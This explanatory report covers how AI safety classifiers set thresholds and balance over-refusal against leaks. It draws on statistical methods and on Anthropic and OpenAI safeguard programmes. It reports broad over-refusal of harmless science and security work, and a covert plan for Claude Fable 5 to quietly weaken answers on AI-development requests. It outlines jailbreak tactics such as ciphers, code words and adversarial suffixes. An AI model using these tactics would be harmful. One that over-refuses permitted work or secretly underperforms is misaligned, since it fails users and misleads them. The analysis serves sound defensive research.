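The Neyman-Pearson lemma assumes that the developer knows both score distributions. Neyman-Pearson classification works from a sample instead, but still seeks the highest recall within a limit on false positives (harmless cases that are blocked). *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows that the obvious method, choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit in the sample, often fails. In 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% limit, the true false positive rate was above 5% about half the time.

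Their solution is to leave a margin. If m of the n harmless requests in the sample score above the threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit α is at most:

Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m

This is the chance that no more than m of the n scores exceed c. The developer picks the largest m that keeps this chance below 5%. With 2,995 requests and a 0.1% limit, m is 0. With 64,000 requests and the same limit, m is 50, so the filter may block up to 0.078% of the sample.

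A larger sample allows a smaller margin and therefore higher recall. With 2,995 requests, the actual false positive rate averages 0.033%, and at that rate the d′ = 3 detector catches 34% of targets. With 64,000 requests, the average rises to 0.08% and recall to about 44%, close to the 46% the detector could achieve at exactly 0.1%.

The same method can limit leakage instead, with the lowest score among the target examples as the threshold. Keeping leakage below 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 target examples, and keeping it below 1% takes 299.

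Some filters, such as a general-purpose model given a written instruction to block certain requests, give only a yes-or-no answer. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) generated different instructions and used exact binomial bounds to find ones that kept leakage below a limit. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so each must pass a stricter test. With 20 candidates, limiting the total risk of a wrong approval to 5% means allowing 0.25% for each, which raises the minimum number of target examples for a 10% leakage limit from 29 to 57. One of their two methods approved no instruction in 4 of 12 settings, but every approved instruction stayed within its limit on fresh test data.

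Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, needs less data but makes a weaker promise. Applied to false positives, it picks the lowest threshold for which:

(harmless requests in the sample above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The highest score among 999 harmless requests can serve as the threshold for a 0.1% limit on over-refusal. If a new harmless request comes from the same population, each of the 1,000 requests is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold and being blocked.

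That chance is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so any particular threshold may do worse. With 999 requests, the chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. A developer who sets one threshold and keeps it for months would probably prefer the Neyman-Pearson guarantee.

Conformal risk control can limit graded harm as well as simple errors. A developer could rate the severity of each leak in the sample from 0 to 1 and use the sum of the ratings at a given threshold in place of the number of leaks. The method then limits the average severity per target request. It works only if making the filter stricter never increases the harm from any request.

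Both methods assume that future requests resemble the sample. Neyman-Pearson classification requires independent requests from one unchanging distribution. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new requests are equally likely to arrive in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) acknowledges that exchangeability may not hold in practice. Both assumptions are more plausible for harmless requests, because attackers deliberately change theirs, so a guaranteed limit on over-refusal is more credible than one on leakage.

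### When the sample doesn't match the traffic

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how much the false positive rate can change when the prompts used to set a threshold differ from those of real users. They set thresholds to block 5% of harmless requests, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts, one detector, MTK, blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless requests, depending on the model it was protecting. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower false positive rates, so the small sample wasn't the main cause.

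The mismatch had also made recall look better than it was. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types for the model Llama-2. When the researchers reset the threshold using real prompts, the false positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and recall fell to 57%.

*SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in models, reports a similar problem. Its detector still separated the two groups on new kinds of text, but the old threshold no longer suited that text. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic fixes such problems and takes much less work than training a new detector.

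Traffic can also drift after launch without causing an error message. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares recent scores with an earlier set. It detected 87% of the artificial shifts, after about 40 requests on average. But those shifts mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a far larger change than a few extra attackers would cause. Leong also tried to repair a conformal guarantee by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. The weighting failed without warning for three of the four classifiers, so collecting a fresh sample is safer.

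A new version of the classifier also needs a new threshold, even if the traffic is the same, because retraining changes the scores. Berlin converts each version's scores to a fixed scale on which a cutoff of 0.5 always gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, so other software can keep using the same cutoff. The conversion uses only harmless requests, which are easier to collect than examples of new attacks.

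### A more accurate classifier with lower recall

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that answered immediately with ones that first wrote out their reasoning. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe content and tested it on nine datasets.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
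| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |

At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe content but also flagged 15.3% of safe content. Cutting that to 1% required a much higher threshold, and most of the unsafe content scored below it.

The researchers traced the problem to overconfidence. They stopped the model at each point in its reasoning and asked for a verdict. In one example, a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools started with a 9% probability of being unsafe. After the reasoning moved on to speculation about scams and vulnerable people, the probability rose to 99%. If more than 1% of harmless requests end up with scores like that, the threshold has to be even higher.

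Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so reasoning must also have moved some harmless requests above many unsafe ones. In a related task, detecting claims that a source text doesn't support, the model QwQ-32B had a recall of 52% without reasoning, 39% with it, and 58% when the scores from the two modes were averaged.

The size of the effect in a real product is uncertain, because the researchers set a separate 1% threshold for each of the nine datasets. Recall with reasoning ranged from 0% to 27% across them, and a product with one threshold for all its traffic might get a different average.

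### What calibration adds

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the requests it scores at 70% are target requests. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested calibration on seven safety datasets, each with about 200 items and roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The six general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence but were right only 74% of the time.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds of every score by one number, T, chosen to fit a labelled sample. With a T of 5, a score of 99% becomes about 71%. In Hu's tests, the best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

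Scaling didn't change the order of the scores or any decision at the 50% threshold, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items. A developer who sets the threshold from a limit on false positives uses only the order of the scores, so calibration doesn't change the result.

Calibration does help a developer who starts by deciding how many over-refusals are as bad as one leak. If that number is 1,000, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of seeking the target. To apply that rule directly, the developer needs scores that are accurate probabilities for real traffic. Hu's scores are calibrated for a test set that is half harmful, so the developer would first have to adjust them for the share of real requests that seek the target. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the 72% in the example becomes about 0.03%.

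A low average calibration error isn't enough either, because the probabilities could still be wrong near the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes this point about detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Checking whether one in 1,000 requests scored at 0.1% seeks the target would take thousands of labelled requests with scores near 0.1%.

### Letting the classifier abstain

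A classifier can pass uncertain requests to a person or a slower system instead of deciding every case. When Hu assumed that people would review the half of the items on which the model was least confident, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. The benefit depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Gemma-2-9B's error rate halved to 8%, but OLMo-2-7B still got 25% of the remaining items wrong, despite having one of the lowest calibration errors.

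No company could have people review half of a chatbot's traffic, but abstaining in a narrow band of scores is feasible. The d′ = 3 detector could block everything above its 0.1% threshold and send requests that score between its 0.1% and 1% thresholds to a second check. Out of a million requests with 100 targets, the second check would receive about 9,000 harmless requests and 29 targets. Harmless requests that score above the band, such as the video script, would still be blocked.

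### Separate thresholds for different groups

A single threshold can meet an overall limit on false positives but exceed it for some groups of users. If 90% of harmless requests are in English with a false positive rate of 0.05%, and the rest are in other languages with a rate of 0.55%, the overall rate is 0.1%. Setting a separate threshold for each language would fix this, but each threshold needs its own sample. Ten languages in three products make 30 groups, which would need a total of 89,850 harmless requests for a 0.1% limit. Even then, with 95% confidence for each group, one or two of the 30 could be over the limit.

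*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for categories with enough data and pools the high-risk categories that have too little. The method was developed for checking the actions that AI systems take through other software. Pooling languages with little data in the same way would give them a usable threshold, though it could still hide a high error rate in one of them.

Equal false positive rates don't guarantee equal recall. When protecting Llama-2, MTK caught 3.4% of attacks translated into Zulu, compared with an average of 57% across attack types. Attackers can choose their language, so the whole system may be only as protective as it is in its weakest language. They can also move to whichever product has the loosest threshold. A looser threshold for a professional group is safer if the developer verifies membership, because anyone can claim to be a biologist.

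### Why developers' own examples flatter recall

Developers tend to write target examples that match their own idea of an attack. They know the policy, so they write clear violations, often in the same style as the classifier's training data, while real attackers keep the versions that get past the classifier.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much the form of an attack can affect detection by adding suffixes, strings of text meant to make a model comply, to 850 harmful requests. With MTK protecting Llama-2, the detector caught 93.5% of the requests without the suffixes but only 11.2% with them. A developer who tested only the plain requests would have overestimated recall against this attack by a factor of about eight. A simple classifier that had done well on held-out parts of its own training data caught almost none of a similar set of attacks on three of the four models.

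A narrow policy can have the same effect. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items in Hu's broader test. More examples of those four types would have made the estimate of its recall more precise but would not have revealed this gap in coverage.

Developers can reduce the bias by having outsiders write some of the examples and by keeping whole types of attack out of the training data. They should also report recall separately for each type, since an average depends on how many examples of each they collected. Finding no leaks in 299 target examples supports a leakage rate below 1% only for similar attacks.

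## Can both errors be reduced at once?

Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a detector with a higher ROC curve. A system can also make each error less harmful, for instance by using a fallback instead of a refusal.

Published improvements often combine better classifiers with policy changes. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards made 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because the company had begun letting people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. That policy change could have reduced false positives without any improvement in the classifier.

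Making each error less harmful also changes the best threshold. Suppose the d′ = 3 detector receives a million requests, 100 of them for the target, and one leak is as bad as 1,000 over-refusals. The best threshold gives 11,700 over-refusals and 23 leaks. If a fallback removes nine tenths of the harm of each over-refusal, one leak is as bad as 10,000 of these milder over-refusals, and the best threshold gives 66,800 over-refusals and 7 leaks. Over-refusals rise nearly sixfold, but their total harm falls by 43%, and leaks fall too.

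### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented attempts to reduce both errors at once. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype with two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. The second scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. With strict thresholds, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product.

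Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the model also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that strict is bound to be hard to break, so the contest alone couldn't show whether the classifiers were accurate.

An improved version gave better evidence because it reduced both errors. It refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the contest's attacks worked against it than against the prototype. However, the contestants had designed their attacks for the prototype and might have done better if they had targeted the new version.

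Much of the improvement came from teaching the classifiers what to allow. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from written rules, and Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the rules describing harmless content, such as school chemistry and the properties of cleaning products. In a test of a later version, including examples generated from these rules improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier that gives low scores to harmless content resembling harmful content can use a lower threshold, which catches more attacks without blocking the harmless content.

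The best-known results come from that later version, which covers only chemical weapons. That version cut the success rate of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within separate limits on everyday chats and on OR-Bench. Because this version had a narrower scope than the prototype, the drop from 44% to 0.38 points overstates how much the detection improved.

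The 0.38-point rise was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. It is also an average over all subjects. On 1,000 everyday chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model itself refused. They blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

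Anthropic measured the drop from 86% to 4.4% on a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025, it put the system online for a week and invited the public to break it. The 339 people who passed at least one of the eight levels spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. No one passed every level in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Successful tactics included using ciphers and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". Breaking the demo was easier than a real attack because the demo graded each answer automatically and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

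### The 2026 successor

Further testing found two ways past the classifiers in the 2025 design. Attackers could get past the one that read requests by scattering the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. They could get past the one that read answers by using code words such as "food flavorings". These tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA's hardest questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. But the size of the drop varied, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

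They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request, then keeps checking the request and answer together as the model writes. This took 50% more compute than the old pair, so they added a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the small classifier checks all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the large one.

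The final version uses a probe as the first stage. A probe multiplies the protected model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already computed these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

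Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because the labels describe whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. During training, the researchers gave the most weight to the points where the probe produced its highest harm scores, so that it wasn't penalised for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so one odd word couldn't trigger a block.

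When the probe passes a conversation to the second classifier, the system gives their two scores nearly equal weight. Combining detectors this way is called an ensemble. The table compares the four designs. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Live traffic refused |
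|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe and ensemble (final) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its final 0.05% refusal rate as a rate for harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system. The drop is measured from the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals in the 2025 paper. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop would be about a third. The 0.05% also counts all flagged requests, including any harmful ones. Because the researchers ran the new system in the background that month without blocking requests, the figure can't show how users or attackers would react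 to being blocked.

The final design refuses more traffic than the two before it, so its lower rate of serious jailbreaks could partly reflect a stricter setting. The clearest evidence of a higher trade-off curve is that refusals and the rate of serious jailbreaks both roughly halved between the old design and the exchange classifier. But the old design had only 13 serious jailbreaks and the exchange classifier had 2. If the two were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of those 15 about a quarter of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction slightly less than 5% of the time. That figure assumes the queries are independent, but queries from the same tester tend to be alike.

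Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design, but they spent about 1,736 hours on it, less than half the time people spent on the 2025 demo. Paid testers also found no jailbreak that got the two-classifier cascade to answer every question in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The measure also leaves out smaller leaks, since a jailbreak that gets answers to five of the eight questions doesn't count as serious.

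The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. The final design uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Part of the saving came from newer classifier models and better engineering, which would have reduced the compute needed for any design. More efficient detection can still reduce errors indirectly, because it lets a developer check all traffic or use a larger second-stage classifier.

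### How a cascade reduces false positives

Suppose the first stage of a cascade flags 98% of target requests and 5% of harmless ones. The second stage reads only the flagged requests, and blocks 95% of the targets and 1% of the harmless ones among them. The rates multiply:

recall = 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

If 100 of a million requests are targets, the first stage sends about 50,000 harmless requests and 98 targets to the second, which blocks about 500 of the harmless requests and 93 of the targets. A single detector would need a d′ of about 4.8 to match these error rates. The final Anthropic design has similar proportions on live traffic, where its probe sends 5.5% of requests to the second stage and the system refuses 0.05%.

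The multiplication is exact if the developer measured the second stage on requests that the first stage had flagged. If the 95% and 1% came from a test on all requests, the multiplication also assumes that the two stages are independent within each group. Harmless requests flagged by the first stage must be no more likely than other harmless requests to trigger the second, and the same must hold among targets. This assumption is often false. For example, a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus may trigger both stages for the same reason.

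In the worst case, the 1% of harmless requests that the second stage would block are all among the 5% that the first stage flags. The cascade's false positive rate is then 1%, which is 20 times the calculated figure. Recall changes much less, because it must be between 93% and 95% however the errors overlap. A developer who multiplies rates from separate tests could therefore estimate recall almost correctly but greatly underestimate over-refusal.

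This cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to fool just one of them. If either stage could block on its own and their errors were independent, recall would rise to 99.9%, but the false positive rate would be about 6%. Anthropic made the first stage of its two-classifier cascade harder to fool by giving it a low threshold, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

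An ensemble doesn't depend on one stage catching everything, because a high score from one detector can make up for a low score from the other. If two detectors each have a d′ of 3 and their scores have a correlation of ρ within each group of requests, averaging the scores gives:

d′ of the average = 3 × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With no correlation between the two detectors, the combined d′ is 4.2, and recall at a 1% false positive rate rises from 75% to 97%. With a correlation of 0.5, recall is 87%. Combining two detectors with identical scores brings no improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. A probe is therefore a good detector to pair with a classifier, even though this one flagged more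 harmless science questions when used alone.

### Training against over-refusal

Better training can also improve a model's own refusals. Kim and Kim trained four small models on 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary instructions, for their main comparison of refusals with and without the stock apology. They tested the models on direct harmful requests and on harmless ones that looked harmful.

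| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the apology raised d′ from 1.8 to 2.6 with AdvBench as the target set, and to 2.1 with MaliciousInstruct. The model therefore became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it may also have become less strict. Its average compliance with jailbreaks across four benchmarks barely changed, from 21% to 20%.

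The apology seems to cause over-refusal because the model learns to connect it with particular words in requests. In a further experiment, the researchers added the apology only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its answers to most other groups of questions changed little. When every safety answer instead began with the neutral phrase "Thank you for asking!", followed by the reasons, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so the repeated formula seems to matter as well as the refusal itself.

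*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a step called contrastive refinement before ordinary safety training. When a model learns to refuse one request, it also becomes more likely to refuse others that it processes similarly, and it processes harmful requests much like harmless ones that share their wording. Contrastive refinement uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes, and adjusts the model's activations at a middle layer to push the two groups apart.

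With this extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts instead of 34%, and its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. That raises d′ from about 1.2 to 2.1. The method's XSTest results are less informative because the harmless lookalikes used in training came from XSTest.

The improvement had other drawbacks. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, a judge model preferred the refined model's general answers to those of the ordinarily trained one only 46% of the time, though it preferred the smallest refined model's answers slightly more than half the time. Llama-3-8B also lost six points on a science quiz. A rival method that removes a "refusal" direction from the activations matched the 71% with almost the same safety, but the judge preferred its answers only 36% of the time. A developer who tracked only refusals and leaks would have missed this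 difference in answer quality. The main results in both papers come from models with at most about 9 billion parameters. Kim and Kim saw the same trend at other sizes but tested no model above 80 billion, so it is unknown how much the largest commercial models would benefit.

### Safe completions

OpenAI changed what it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how OpenAI's older model o3 handled two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more sinister. It had learned to respond based on the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise by rewording the question.

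Safe completion judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. When asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

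OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness than the refusal model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

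OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on wrongdoing to allow more general information, and its automated graders judged safety by company policy. The human reviewers are a useful check because they didn't see that policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%.

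Leaks also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training. An attacker might also piece together something dangerous from many general answers.

A partial answer that leaves out what a harmless user needed is still an over-refusal, though a milder one. A licensed pyrotechnician who gets a checklist instead of a calculation still has to find the numbers elsewhere. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the model's existing refusal boundary but steering refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives. If the boundary stays the same, so does the operating point, and only the harm from each over-refusal falls.

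### Looser thresholds for verified users

When attackers and defenders send the same request, the developer needs other evidence, such as the user's identity, to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, which could be the first step in either fixing the software or attacking it.

OpenAI started a pilot in February 2026 that let people verify their identity to use its models for higher-risk security work. In April, it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting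 what models can do towards checking who uses them. Approved customers are still subject to other safeguards and are not allowed to extend their access to outside users, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

An invented example shows how verification can reduce both errors. Suppose the d′ = 3 detector receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers, and one leak is as bad as 100 over-refusals. Half of the requests come from verified users, including only five of the attackers' requests. The developer sets the best threshold separately for verified and unverified users.

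| Group | Harmless requests | Target requests | Over-refusals | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one threshold | 9,900 | 100 | 666 (6.7%) | 6.6 |
| Verified users | 4,995 | 5 | 58 (1.2%) | 1.2 |
| Unverified users | 4,905 | 95 | 492 (10%) | 4.1 |

With separate thresholds, over-refusals fall from 666 to 550 and leaks from 6.6 to about 5.2. The classifier hasn't changed, but the system has more information.

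Part of this improvement requires more refusals of harmless people who can't or won't verify. Attackers are now a larger share of the unverified group, so its best threshold is stricter, and over-refusals there rise from 6.7% to 10%. If the developer kept the old public threshold, nobody would face a stricter filter than before, but leaks would rise to about 7.5.

The people left out may include students, hobbyists and volunteers who maintain small software projects. OpenAI says it wants to reach legitimate defenders of every size, and argues that clear criteria and automated checks avoid arbitrary decisions about who may defend themselves. But it first offered its most permissive model to vetted companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists open-source teams and large enterprises among the first participants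 in the wider programme. Objective criteria can still favour established professionals if they require documents or an employer that a capable amateur lacks. The share of legitimate applicants turned away, by country and type of work, would show how serious this is.

Verification also reduces users' privacy somewhat. They have to prove who they are, and OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, under which the company doesn't keep customers' data. Such limits are reasonable, since OpenAI can't easily detect misuse that it can't see. But a security company investigating a break-in may handle a client's passwords and private files, and might have to choose between confidentiality and the more permissive model. Keeping the records in storage that the customer controls could be a compromise, and Anthropic has announced such storage for enterprise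 customers.

A stolen account is a more direct threat because it gives an attacker the looser threshold. In the example, the filter misses 23% of target requests from verified users but only 4% of those from unverified users. If attackers bought or stole enough accounts to send 50 of their 100 requests as verified users, about 14 would leak, more than twice as many as with one threshold for everyone. The programme leaks more than a single threshold would once about 13 of the 100 requests come from verified accounts. A dishonest employee with a genuine account has the same effect, and rechecking identity documents wouldn't reveal the misuse.

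Monitoring can limit the damage if the developer notices unusual behaviour and closes the account quickly. The developer could also require a physical security key at each login, which would make accounts harder to steal, though not harder for their owners to misuse. A looser threshold makes verified accounts more valuable to attackers, so the share of attackers among verified users may rise after the programme begins.

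## What happened when Anthropic moved the boundary for Claude Fable 5?

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic made at least five changes to what Claude Fable 5 and its successors block, and explained most of them publicly. It usually gave a figure for how often the safeguards would trigger, but seldom reported recall before and after a change, so it is often unclear whether the company had built a better detector or only moved the threshold.

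### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 launched with different settings for different subjects. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic sent most requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. In cybersecurity, it used classifiers meant to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also deliberately blocked probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which was much larger than in any earlier launch. Only requests that looked very clearly safe got through.

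For a given classifier, widening the margin means lowering the threshold. Suppose the d′ = 3 detector receives a million requests, 100 of them for the target, and the developer lowers the threshold so that it blocks 5% of harmless requests instead of 1%. The system then blocks 16 more requests for the target and 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,500 harmless requests for each extra target request. The wider margin is worthwhile only if a leak is at least about 2,500 times as bad as an over-refusal.

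Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said this was no longer enough because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

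Anthropic also argued that the alternative to a broad block was to hold the model back for weeks or months. This is a good argument for the initial block. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway, so the block left them little worse off than a delay would have. But it doesn't justify keeping the block once a more accurate classifier is ready.

Even a useless detector has almost perfect recall if it blocks almost everything, so the launch setting for biology is not evidence of how good the classifier was.

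More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took this to mean a false positive rate of roughly 5%. He objected that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often in his company's tests, and that common terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, were often enough to trigger them. Both the 95% figure and his account could be right, since he was testing only security work. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

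### What the safeguards did to benchmark scores

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered blocked questions automatically. Through the API, which developers use to build on the model, the same questions got a refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback. So independent evaluators had to decide what they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several of them dealt with this.

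Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test. With the fallback on, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model ranked 94th.

The 37.6-point difference between the two scores consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. If Opus 4.8 got 93% of the blocked questions right, the safeguards blocked about 40%. These are exam questions, so nearly all of those blocks were over-refusals. On the overall Vals Index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of its tasks involve the blocked subjects.

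Someone using Claude's app would hardly have noticed the over-refusals on GPQA, because the app fell back to Opus 4.8, which is good at such questions. A developer who hadn't switched on the fallback would have got no answer to more than a third of the GPQA questions. The over-refusals therefore did much more harm without the fallback, even though the classifier and threshold were the same.

The fallback reduces performance more on long tasks. Agents' Last Exam tests whether AI agents can complete extended pieces of work, and its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The second group may have contained harder tasks, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the safeguards' effect. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were in the second group,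 the combined pass rate would be 21.0%, but the published rate is 22.0%, which would fit a share of about 15%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic had said it needed the prompts to detect new attacks and to find and reduce false positives.

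### Making a hidden safeguard visible

The launch version also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page system card that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The original wording, quoted in the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, shows that Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activations or make small changes to its weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

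Although the average was 0.03%, the rate could have been high for the organisations concerned. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened up to 30% of their requests. If they sent 1%, it would have weakened up to 3%.

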